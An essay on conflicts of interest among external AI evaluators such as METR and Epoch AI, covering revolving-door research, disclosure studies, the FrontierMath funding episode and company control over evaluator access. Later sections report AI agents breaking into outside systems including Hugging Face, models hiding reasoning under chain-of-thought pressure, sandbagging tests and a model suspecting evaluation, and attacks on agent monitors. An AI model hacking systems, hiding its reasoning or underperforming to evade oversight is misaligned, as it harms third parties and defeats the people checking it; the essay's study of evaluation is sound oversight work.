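Credit rating is probably the closest comparison. A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company sometimes hires the analyst who rated it. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied these moves in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, using other agencies' ratings of the same company to estimate what the analyst's rating would have been without the job. If the analyst's rating rose relative to the others as the move approached, the company's finances could not easily explain the rise, because the other agencies were assessing the same finances.

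One study found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before switching jobs, but not those of the other companies they covered. This makes it hard to attribute the inflation to general leniency.

Patent examiners behave in a similar way. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency also extended to firms that might have hired them but didn't. Tracking job moves would therefore miss many of the lenient examiners, because they never left the patent office.

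Kempf (2020) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *The Job Rating Game*, which studied analysts who rated securitised debt (bundles of loans sold to investors). Investment banks assemble these securities and also hire rating analysts. Kempf linked the analysts' careers to the securities they had rated and found that those who went on to investment banks were more accurate than colleagues who rated similar products at the same time.

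Government lawyers can also gain from being tough. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) tracked 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through 284 civil cases over misleading accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. Its measures of how aggressive enforcement was included the damages the SEC collected and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. Overall, lawyers who later left for private law firms were associated with more aggressive enforcement, though some narrower groups of cases showed signs of leniency.

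Research on auditors has examined what happens when a former auditor works for a client that their old colleagues audit. In *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals*, Menon and Williams (2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director reported larger abnormal accruals. Accruals are accounting entries for money that has not yet changed hands, and unusually large ones can be a sign that managers are manipulating profits. Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005) found little sign of this in *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality*, a study of executives hired into financial reporting jobs. Former partners may have more influence over their old firms than more junior auditors do, which could explain some of the difference in findings.

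### Why the results differ

The results can be reconciled if analysts want to impress the whole industry but also avoid upsetting a future employer. The analysts Kempf studied were more accurate in general, but not when they rated securities that their future employers had underwritten. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found inflated ratings only for the future employer.

It also matters what the next employer is looking for. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who can build a strong case, and an SEC lawyer can show this by winning cases. The firm isn't usually the defendant, so it has no reason to resent the lawyer's success. But a company may well resent an analyst who gave its own debt a bad rating.

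AI evaluators are mostly in the second position, because they test the companies that might hire them. Kempf's exception applied to a limited part of each analyst's work, but it could apply to nearly every assessment done by a researcher at METR, which has assessed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The effect of job prospects probably also depends on the type of assessment. METR staff have spent weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new vulnerabilities in both. A company's security team would be glad to hire someone who can do that, so wanting a job there should make a tester try harder. A reviewer who publicly calls a company's safety argument weak shows a different skill, but also embarrasses the executives who approved the argument. If job prospects make staff go easier on a company, this is more likely to happen in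 a public review than in a security test.

This would be hard to test, because evaluators have no common scale like the one the credit analysts used, and often only one evaluator sees a given model before its release.

### The auditors' cooling-off rule

Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had come from its audit firm, Arthur Andersen. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 206 bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller, chief accounting officer or equivalent worked for that firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began.

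The SEC's rules cover anyone in a role overseeing financial reporting. They apply to the lead and reviewing partners and to other audit team members who spent more than ten hours on the work, with exceptions for some mergers and emergencies.

Suppose an audit manager works on a bank's accounts for 2025, and the bank files them at the end of February 2026. In June the bank hires the manager as its chief financial officer. The audit firm can no longer audit the bank's 2026 accounts. If the bank had waited until the firm had completed the 2026 audit without the manager, the firm could have remained its auditor. The wait can last longer than a year because it depends on the audit cycle.

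Section 206 disqualifies the audit firm if the manager takes the job, but it doesn't forbid the move. This gives both sides a reason to wait, since the firm would lose a client and the bank would have to find a new auditor quickly because the law requires an audit.

This incentive would largely disappear with AI evaluators, because outside evaluation is voluntary and a company whose evaluator had to withdraw could go without one. The company could even get rid of a troublesome evaluator by hiring one of the evaluator's researchers.

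Section 206 also does nothing about leniency that never leads to a senior job. An auditor who is lenient because they expect a job offer breaks no cooling-off rule if the offer never comes, or if they leave to run the bank's marketing.

The SEC has a separate rule for people moving in the other direction. A former employee of a client may join the audit firm but may not take part in, or influence, the audit of any period when they worked for the client. This is a good rule for evaluators to copy. It would bar Benton from reviewing Anthropic's conduct before September 2026 but not its conduct in 2027.

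### What a one-year rule would cost an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator about the size of METR has 40 staff, 28 of them researchers. Five of the researchers used to work at Anthropic, and two of those five joined in the past year. The evaluator bars recruits from assessing their former employer for one year.

If each of the two recruits would otherwise have spent 40% of their time on Anthropic, the rule requires the evaluator to reassign only 0.8 of a researcher-year, or about 3% of its research time. The recruits can work on OpenAI's models in the meantime.

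The loss of knowledge is much larger. The rule excludes two of the five people with inside knowledge of Anthropic, and their knowledge is the most current. By the time they become eligible, Anthropic will have released new models and probably rebuilt some of the systems they remember.

METR published six assessments of Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring between March and early November 2026. A recruit who had left Anthropic at the end of 2025 would have had to sit out all of them. METR assigned one staff member to the March monitoring exercise for three weeks. When only one person does an assessment, barring the best-qualified candidate can noticeably change the findings.

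A one-year bar on joining a company the evaluator has assessed would be worse. METR assesses most of the leading companies, so researchers who left would in effect give up a year of work in their industry. Suppose an evaluator normally hires ten researchers a year and three of them turn it down because of this clause. It would lose three researchers entirely to delay perhaps one or two departures.

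The evaluator may also be unable to enforce the clause. California law voids most agreements that stop people from taking a new job, and METR's office is in Berkeley. The evaluator could ask AI companies to promise not to hire its staff, but that promise could violate the same law and antitrust rules. Keeping departing staff on the payroll for a year would cost up to half a million dollars per person.

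A rule modelled on section 206 would restrict the evaluator instead of the employee. If one researcher left for OpenAI and another for Anthropic, and each had recently assessed their new employer, the evaluator would have to stop assessing both companies for a year. There are so few qualified evaluators that no one may be able to take over, which would leave the public without those assessments.

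A narrower rule for recruits from AI companies seems worthwhile. For their first year, they should not lead an assessment of their former employer, score its results or decide its conclusions, and they should never assess their own past work. They could still tell the team what to ask for, so the evaluator would keep most of their knowledge, though it would need some discipline about who makes the decisions. For staff who leave, the lighter tools below look better than any waiting period.

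### Notice of job talks

US auditors already work under a similar rule. The professional code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants requires members of an audit team to tell their firm promptly if they are discussing a job with the client. They must then leave the audit until they have turned the job down or stopped seeking it.

An evaluator could do the same, but it would have to define when talks begin. Recruiters probably write to good AI researchers every week, so a rule that counted every message would exclude almost all of them. A sensible trigger would be the researcher's first reply showing interest, an application or an agreed interview. The rule would then have applied to the researcher who had seven interviews at OpenAI by the time the first one was agreed.

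Staff may not want to tell their manager that they are thinking of leaving, especially if they might stay. The evaluator could let them tell a compliance officer or director, who would then move them to another project without giving a reason. Colleagues on a team of three would guess why, but that is a fairly minor drawback.

Job offers that staff have refused may also matter. Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before joining METR, and could probably get such offers again. A notice rule wouldn't apply, because there are no talks to report. But recusing someone for being employable would be unreasonable, since the same standard would disqualify every good researcher an evaluator has.

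### Reviewing a leaver's past work

When a researcher leaves for a company they assessed, the evaluator can review their work on that assessment. US law has required this of credit rating agencies since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If an analyst joins a company whose rating they worked on in the previous year, the agency must check whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating and revise it if necessary.

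When an employee of an AI evaluator takes a job at an AI company, a colleague without ties to that company could check which tests the employee dropped, how they scored borderline results and which criticisms disappeared between drafts. Of the measures discussed here, only this review works when nobody foresaw the move, because it starts when the new job becomes known.

Reviewing a former employee's work depends on good records. The company may have withdrawn the version of the model that the employee tested, so the reviewer would need the original transcripts, scores and drafts. Evaluators that delete confidential material soon after a project, for understandable reasons, would have little to review. By the time a reviewer finds that a report was too favorable, the model may have been in use for months, and the evaluator can only publish a correction.

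Knowing that a review will follow might do more good than the review itself, because a researcher who plans to join a company has less reason to slant a finding in its favor if a former colleague will soon read the drafts.

### A public register of moves

Dodd-Frank requires credit rating agencies to tell the SEC when certain former employees go to work for companies the agencies rate, and the SEC publishes these reports. AI evaluators have no similar requirement. A useful register of staff moves at evaluators would list arrivals and departures, with dates, old and new employers, and the assessments each person worked on.

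The last item matters most because dates alone invite unfair guesses. For example, METR published a summary of its advice on OpenAI's gpt-oss models on 23 October 2025, around the time that Cunningham moved from OpenAI. A suspicious reader could infer a connection, but Cunningham is an economist who works on other subjects, and there is no sign of any involvement in the advice. A register that listed assignments would settle such questions in one line.

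Former staff don't have to tell an evaluator where they are going, though most will eventually announce it. The evaluator could ask them as they leave and record "not stated" if they decline to answer.

A register would also let researchers repeat the study of credit analysts on AI evaluators' staff, but not soon. If an evaluator loses three people a year to AI companies, it will take ten years to record 30 moves. Pooling several evaluators' registers would speed this up. Even a pooled register would miss staff who were lenient to companies that never hired them, a pattern Tabakovic and Wollmann found among patent examiners.

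## What disclosure does to readers and to those who disclose

A public register of job moves would be a form of disclosure, as are many of the remedies a small evaluator can afford. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah noted in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure. It is popular partly because nobody has to sell shares, leave a project or turn down money. Whether it protects readers depends on how they use the information and how people behave after disclosing a tie.

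The best-documented disclosure failure in AI evaluation involves FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's money.

### OpenAI's money and the FrontierMath test

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark, or fixed set of problems for comparing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, and the best models could solve about 2% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI kept the problems private because a model trained on the answers can score well without being good at mathematics.

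But OpenAI could see them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December.

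OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. On the same day, Epoch AI added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch AI did not mention in that sentence that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions.

Six of the contributing mathematicians were unaware that OpenAI had exclusive access, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). The contract stopped Epoch AI from naming OpenAI. Epoch AI acknowledged that it could still have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but it told only some of them.

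The story became public in January 2025, when a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open, particularly with the mathematicians. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and its current policy is to publish both.

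Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch AI had a holdout set of problems, which it kept from OpenAI so it could check the company's scores independently. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the set was still in development and that Epoch AI could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had used the set. The clarification then described a set of 50 problems that OpenAI would get without the solutions.

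The economist Paul Romer thought that giving a company the problems but withholding the solutions was a sham. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that the company can pay mathematicians to solve the problems. This is a fair objection if the company is determined to cheat. But withholding the solutions still protects against the more ordinary failure of answers ending up in the training data by accident.

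Epoch AI's later design was better. OpenAI also funded Tier 4, a set of even harder problems, but Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 48 problems it uses for testing, along with their solutions.

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently. Epoch AI published its own results for the released model on 18 April 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3*. The model scored around 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

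### What the late disclosure damaged

The late disclosure most clearly harmed the mathematicians. Some might have refused to write problems for OpenAI, or asked for more money, and an apology in January came too late to give them that choice. Readers also spent six weeks thinking that Epoch AI had built the test without help from any company it would be testing, and waited another month to learn what OpenAI could see.

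The episode did not show that o3's score was false. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*) and demanded to know whether the company had trained on the problems. Epoch AI had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not. An OpenAI researcher later wrote that the company hadn't trained on the problems and had downloaded them long after it froze o3's training data, but outsiders could not check this.

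The drop from 25% to 10% could have innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software. OpenAI may also have tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI showed in December, according to ARC Prize, which runs another benchmark.

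The holdout sets allow a better test. If OpenAI's models had learned from the solutions the company had, they should do better on the problems those solutions cover than on the ones whose solutions Epoch AI held out. Epoch AI has published this comparison for several later models in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| OpenAI model | Problem set | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved among held-out problems |
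|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, the models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's scores that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That seems right, but the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a modest benefit from access. Comparing an Anthropic or Google model's scores on the same two groups of problems would help test this, because neither company had the solutions to either group.

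GPT-5.4 Pro's results on Tiers 1–3 are in the opposite direction, but Epoch AI reports that the difference is not statistically significant. With only 53 held-out solutions, the comparison isn't very sensitive. A rough calculation puts the true gap between 5 points in favour of the held-out problems and 25 points against them.

None of these comparisons covers the version of o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024. OpenAI probably didn't train it on the problems, but the evidence for this is mostly OpenAI's word.

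Errors in the problems themselves were a much larger fault in the results, and had nothing to do with OpenAI. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Eight months earlier, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) had put the known uncorrected errors at 2%. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the corrections raised all models' scores but left their ranking similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the new version, so any help OpenAI got from its access didn't give it a lasting lead.

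Even a perfect conflict disclosure in November 2024 would not have warned anyone about the errors. Some readers spent the following year arguing about OpenAI's access, which was a real problem, but the errors were distorting the scores more.

### Advisers who exaggerate after disclosing

Disclosure can make biased advice worse. The classic experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Participants acting as estimators saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, and earned more the closer their guesses were to its value. Advisers examined the jar up close and suggested a value to each estimator. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the estimator guessed high.

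Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a conflict suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about it and about $24 when they did, so disclosure added roughly $4 of exaggeration. The estimators allowed for some of this, but not enough, and their average guess rose from about $17 without disclosure to about $18 with it.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two reasons advisers might exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may do so strategically, because they expect the listener to discount their advice, or they may feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the listener has been warned.

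The effect on listeners is less certain. Sunita Sah repeated the research in 2019 and, like Cain and colleagues, found little or no sign that disclosure led people to guess higher, guess less accurately or discount the advice more. On this evidence, disclosure doesn't protect listeners, though it may not harm them much.

Other experiments have found the opposite effect on advisers. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Church and Kuang let listeners pay to punish their advisers, and disclosure then reduced bias. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers worked under a strong norm of putting the client first.

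Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that we can learn much about real professions from the favourable experiments. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make an adviser's deliberate lies unrealistically obvious, and so easy to punish.

Unlike a student paid to exaggerate the value of a jar of coins, AI evaluators have strong norms about accuracy and a reputation to lose. Public criticism of Epoch AI also worked as a sanction, because Epoch AI changed its practice afterwards. But critics could punish the concealed contract only because it became public. A slightly lenient judgement about a model's safety would be much harder to punish, since nobody may ever learn that it was wrong.

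An evaluator can make exaggeration harder by choosing its wording before testing. For example, it could commit to calling a risk "low" only if the model fails at least 18 of 20 tasks. If the model fails 15, the evaluator can't call the risk "low" in the hope that readers will take it to mean "moderate". This works less well for reviews of a company's argument, because those reviews produce no score.

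Disclosure may also change which ties people accept. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises research on US laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. The 2012 federal law had little effect on the average payment but led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public posting, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

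Evaluators might respond in the same way. A researcher embarrassed to list a $90 dinner could easily decline it, while an organisation that depends on a $900,000 contract would list it and keep the contract. Readers would still benefit from having fewer trivial entries to look through, but the ties that matter most would remain.

People can also avoid disclosure by changing the form of a tie. In a doctoral thesis with the same title as the coin-jar paper, Cain warned that people may avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure rule, even if doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. If an evaluator had to disclose cash but not free computing, an AI company could give it computing instead of cash.

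### Readers who comply and readers who discount everything

A disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. For *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger, who chose between two dice lotteries, A and B, with different prizes. In an earlier trial of the prizes, 98% of people preferred A.

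In 93 of the 120 pairs, the adviser would win a roll of the dice only if the stranger chose B. Most of these advisers recommended B. The share of strangers who chose B was 76% when advisers disclosed their incentive, compared with 42% when they did not.

People who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable about rejecting it. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure sounds like a request for a favour. They found that people felt less pressure when someone else made the disclosure, when they could choose in private, and when they had a chance to change their minds.

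An official might feel pressure to accept an evaluator's method if the evaluator explained in a meeting that its next contract depended on it. Someone reading a safety report at home is not under this pressure. The official can easily avoid it by reading the disclosure in a public register beforehand and deciding after the meeting.

Readers don't know how much to discount the claims of someone who discloses a conflict of interest. Cain argued that for disclosure to work, people have to estimate how far a tie has influenced someone and then correct for it. Both steps are hard. Much bias is unintentional, so readers looking for signs of corruption may underestimate it. Many patients accept that payments influence doctors in general but can't imagine payments influencing their own doctor.

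People also struggle to ignore a number once they have heard it. In a study that Cain describes, participants added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a date, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses drifted towards that date. A reader who learns that an evaluator put the chance of a dangerous failure at 2% may keep their own estimate close to 2%, even after reading that the company paid for the work.

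Other readers discount company-funded research too much. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012), 269 US doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The researchers randomly varied each trial's quality and whether its funder was given as a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) or not at all. The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they trusted company-funded trials less at every level of quality. Their odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company funded the trial as when the NIH did.

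The doctors' wariness could be unfair to a well-run trial, but they had some reason for it. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review of 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks on the quality of methods did not explain the difference. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most checks and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment.

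Some of the gap may be innocent, for example if companies mostly test drugs they expect to work. Some may come from decisions that a quality check misses, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival. An AI evaluator could similarly skew its results by choosing tasks that a model will probably fail, even if it scores them correctly.

AI evaluation has nothing like the Cochrane review. A reader who learns that OpenAI paid an evaluator has no average to fall back on.

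### How much should a tie change a reader's mind?

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a model's risk is low. An evaluator tests the model and reports either "low" or "high". If the evaluator is unbiased, it reports "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 20% of the time when it is high.

It is easier to see what follows with 1,000 such models, of which 700 are low-risk and 300 are high-risk. The unbiased evaluator reports "low" for 630 of the low-risk models and 60 of the high-risk ones. Of the 690 models with a "low" report, 630 deserve it, or about 91%. The reader should therefore raise their confidence from 70% to 91%. This is Bayes' rule:

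0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.91

Now suppose that a conflict of interest makes the evaluator miss more dangers, so that it reports "low" for half the high-risk models. It then issues 780 "low" reports, of which 630 are right, so a "low" report should raise the reader's confidence that a model is low-risk from 70% to only 81%. If the evaluator reported "low" for 90% of the high-risk models, as it does for the low-risk ones, its report would be uninformative, and the reader's confidence should stay at 70%.

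From a disclosure, the reader learns that the tie exists, but not whether it has raised the 20% to 25%, 50% or 90%. A reader who thinks it equally likely that the tie had no effect and that it raised the figure to 50% should use the average, 35%, and end up at about 86%. That is a sensible answer across many evaluators, but it is too harsh on an evaluator that resisted the pressure and too generous to one that gave in.

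The drug-trial figures suggest that even a moderate-sounding bias can remove nearly all the value of a reassuring report. If a conflict produced 27% more "low" reports in this example, and all the extra ones were for high-risk models, the reader's confidence should rise only from 70% to 72%. This is a pessimistic case because some of the extra favourable results in medicine may be correct. Drug trials also differ from AI evaluations in many ways.

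Bad news is often more convincing from a friendly evaluator than from a neutral one, but friendliness alone does not make it so. The table compares the unbiased evaluator with two friendly ones, starting from the same 70% chance of low risk.

| Evaluator | Reports "low" when risk is low | Reports "low" when risk is high | Chance risk is low after a "low" report | Chance risk is high after a "high" report |
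|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 90% | 20% | 91% | 77% |
| Friendly, misses real dangers | 90% | 50% | 81% | 68% |
| Friendly, also avoids false alarms | 98% | 50% | 82% | 91% |

If a friendly evaluator misses more real dangers than an unbiased one but raises just as many false alarms, both its warnings and its all-clears are less informative. Its warnings deserve more weight than an unbiased evaluator's only if its friendliness reduces false alarms by a larger proportion than true ones. In this example, false alarms would have to fall from 10% to below about 6%.

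An evaluator that is afraid of annoying a company will probably check damaging results twice before reporting them and drop the doubtful ones, so readers can take the ones it reports seriously. They should give less credit to mild criticism, because an evaluator could add a few harmless complaints to a favourable report to look independent. The criticism has to be something the company would have spent money to avoid, such as a finding that delays a release.

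Epoch AI's score of around 10% for o3 was awkward for OpenAI, its funder, so readers had little reason to attribute it to loyalty. However, Epoch AI had been criticised throughout January for being too close to OpenAI and had its own reputation to repair. A conflict of interest can therefore make an evaluator harsher after a scandal, which readers will miss if they assume that ties to a company always produce leniency.

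### When a report discloses no conflicts

Conflicts may exist even when a report discloses none. The first versions of the FrontierMath paper did not acknowledge OpenAI, and a careful reader in November 2024 could reasonably have concluded that no AI company was involved.

If a report doesn't mention a conflict, as with METR's reports, there may have been none, or the evaluator may have mitigated or missed one. With FrontierMath, Epoch AI was silent because a contract forbade it to name the company.

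How much readers can infer from the absence of a disclosure depends on how reliably evaluators disclose their ties. Suppose 400 of 1,000 reports involve a significant tie and the evaluators disclose half of them. Of the 800 reports without a disclosure, 200 have a hidden tie, or one in four. If the evaluators disclosed 95% of ties, only 20 of the 620 reports without a disclosure would have one, or about 3%.

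Cain cites a 2001 survey which found that scientific articles disclosed less than 1% of conflicts of interest. AI evaluators probably disclose a larger share, but nobody has measured it.

An explicit statement is more useful than silence. If authors write "No author owns shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI did not pay for this work" and it turns out to be false, they would have to answer for it. "The authors declare no conflicts of interest" is weaker, because each author may have used a different definition of a conflict.

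### What a good disclosure contains

Epoch AI's successive statements about FrontierMath show how much a disclosure can leave out. The table compares the sentence Epoch AI added to its paper in December 2024, its January 2025 clarification and its much later note on GPT-5.4.

| What a reader needs | December 2024 | January 2025 | GPT-5.4 note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tie | OpenAI gave "support" | OpenAI commissioned and owned the problems | OpenAI funded the test |
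| Amount paid | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Extent of access | Not given | Everything except the solutions to 50 problems | Exact number of problems and solutions |
| Timing | Not given | When Epoch AI sought and got permission to disclose | Access to the model before release |
| Who stepped aside | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| What remained unchecked | Not given | Holdout set unfinished | Scores on held-out problems given separately |

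The GPT-5.4 note, though only a few sentences long, is the most useful to someone reading a score. It states the extent of OpenAI's access and reports separate results for the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and those whose solutions Epoch AI held out. Readers can compare the two figures instead of guessing how far the tie might have affected the score.

Few conflicts allow such a neat comparison. For the others, a disclosure should describe the tie specifically enough for a reader to identify the pressure it creates. "Support" could mean a grant, free computing or a contract that gives the sponsor the answers, and each creates a different risk.

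A disclosure should also give the amount of money involved, or at least a range, and preferably its share of the evaluator's income. Non-financial ties vary in size too. A week of access to an unreleased model is a smaller favour than a year with a desk in the company's office.

Dates show whether the tie existed while people were making judgements. A researcher who sold their shares the day before publication still held them during testing, while one who sold before testing began did not. The disclosure should come before contributors agree to take part and before readers see the first result.

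Readers also need to know who stepped aside and from what. "We managed this conflict" could mean that a researcher left the project or that a manager talked to them.

Finally, the evaluator should list what it did not check. This list is often the most valuable part of a disclosure because it applies whether or not the conflict had any effect. For example, in its notes on testing xAI's Grok 4 in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI disclosed that xAI had paid for the evaluation and provided computing credits, and that Epoch AI had signed no non-disclosure agreement and would publish the results whatever they were. It also said that it had limited the length of the model's responses on xAI's recommendation, and that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems. Readers can therefore see that the 2% score may be too low. The only obvious omission is the amount xAI paid.

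A full disclosure would fit in a paragraph. For an invented company, it might read:

> Company X paid us $240,000 for this assessment, about 6% of our expected income this year, and gave us computing credits worth $90,000 at public prices. The payment did not depend on our findings. We signed the contract on 3 March and tested the model from 10 March to 4 April. One researcher owns shares in Company X and took no part. Another left Company X last year and advised us on which documents to request, but did not choose tests, score results or edit this report. Company X chose the version of the model that we tested. We did not check whether the released version behaves the same way, or whether the model had seen our questions in training.

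A reader could see from this that the tested version might differ from the released one, and could look for a second evaluation that covers the gap. They still couldn't tell how much the $240,000 had influenced anyone. Publishing such a paragraph takes an evaluator perhaps an hour, if its contract with the company allows it.

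## Company control over access and publication

An evaluator still depends on the company it evaluates even if it takes no money from AI companies and none of its staff or directors has ties to one. The company decides whether to give the evaluator access, what to show it and sometimes whether it may publish. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public record of this control, because METR states in each one what it saw and what rights Anthropic had over the text.

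### Invitation and contract

A company that invites an evaluator can also limit what the evaluator reviews. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR noted that it had not reviewed two other sections, on chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who heard only that METR had reviewed the report could easily assume it had covered all of it.

The evaluator then signs a nondisclosure agreement. METR and Anthropic have a mutual one, which is why Anthropic reads METR's reviews before release. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California lawmaker behind two new laws on AI auditors, has pointed out that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can pose a conflict of interest. But evaluators can hardly avoid such contracts, because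 companies won't share secrets without a promise of confidentiality.

METR's own rules add to the secrecy. Only the researchers on a project know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff should not use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. Even confirming that METR does not have access to something counts as a slip, because a listener could work out by elimination what it does have access to. The public therefore often learns about an engagement only when METR publishes something.

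### The evidence the company supplies

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what happens next. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of its report, including the passages it planned to redact from the public version. It later shared a draft of its own internal review. METR sent back a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous capability, and then asked for more detail on five topics.

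One of these was the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. If a company penalises a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to hide the reasoning instead of changing its behaviour. Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. The correction depended on Anthropic's willingness to investigate.

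METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed one employee by the time it finished its review. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with Anthropic's, but one interview is a weak check.

Evaluators also rely on the company to find the evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set it had missed in that search, which led it to a fourth incident, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing for an outside reviewer evidently made Anthropic more thorough,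 but if its staff had overlooked the same set again, METR would probably never have known about it.

The access a company grants can change how an evaluator interprets a result. Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered correctly, but OpenAI had let Apollo read its reasoning as well. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of these samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo could have reported only the correct answers, which look reassuring on their own.

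Evaluators' access also depends on how much time they are given. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

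### Drafts and the company's comments

METR and Anthropic spent about two months revising their documents in response to each other. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The published version lists 9 minor issues and 3 significant ones, some of which were not in the earlier version.

The more favourable explanation for the falling count is that Anthropic fixed its report. METR wrote that the published report addressed many of the issues it had raised. If that is why the count fell, the review succeeded, because it left the public with a better report.

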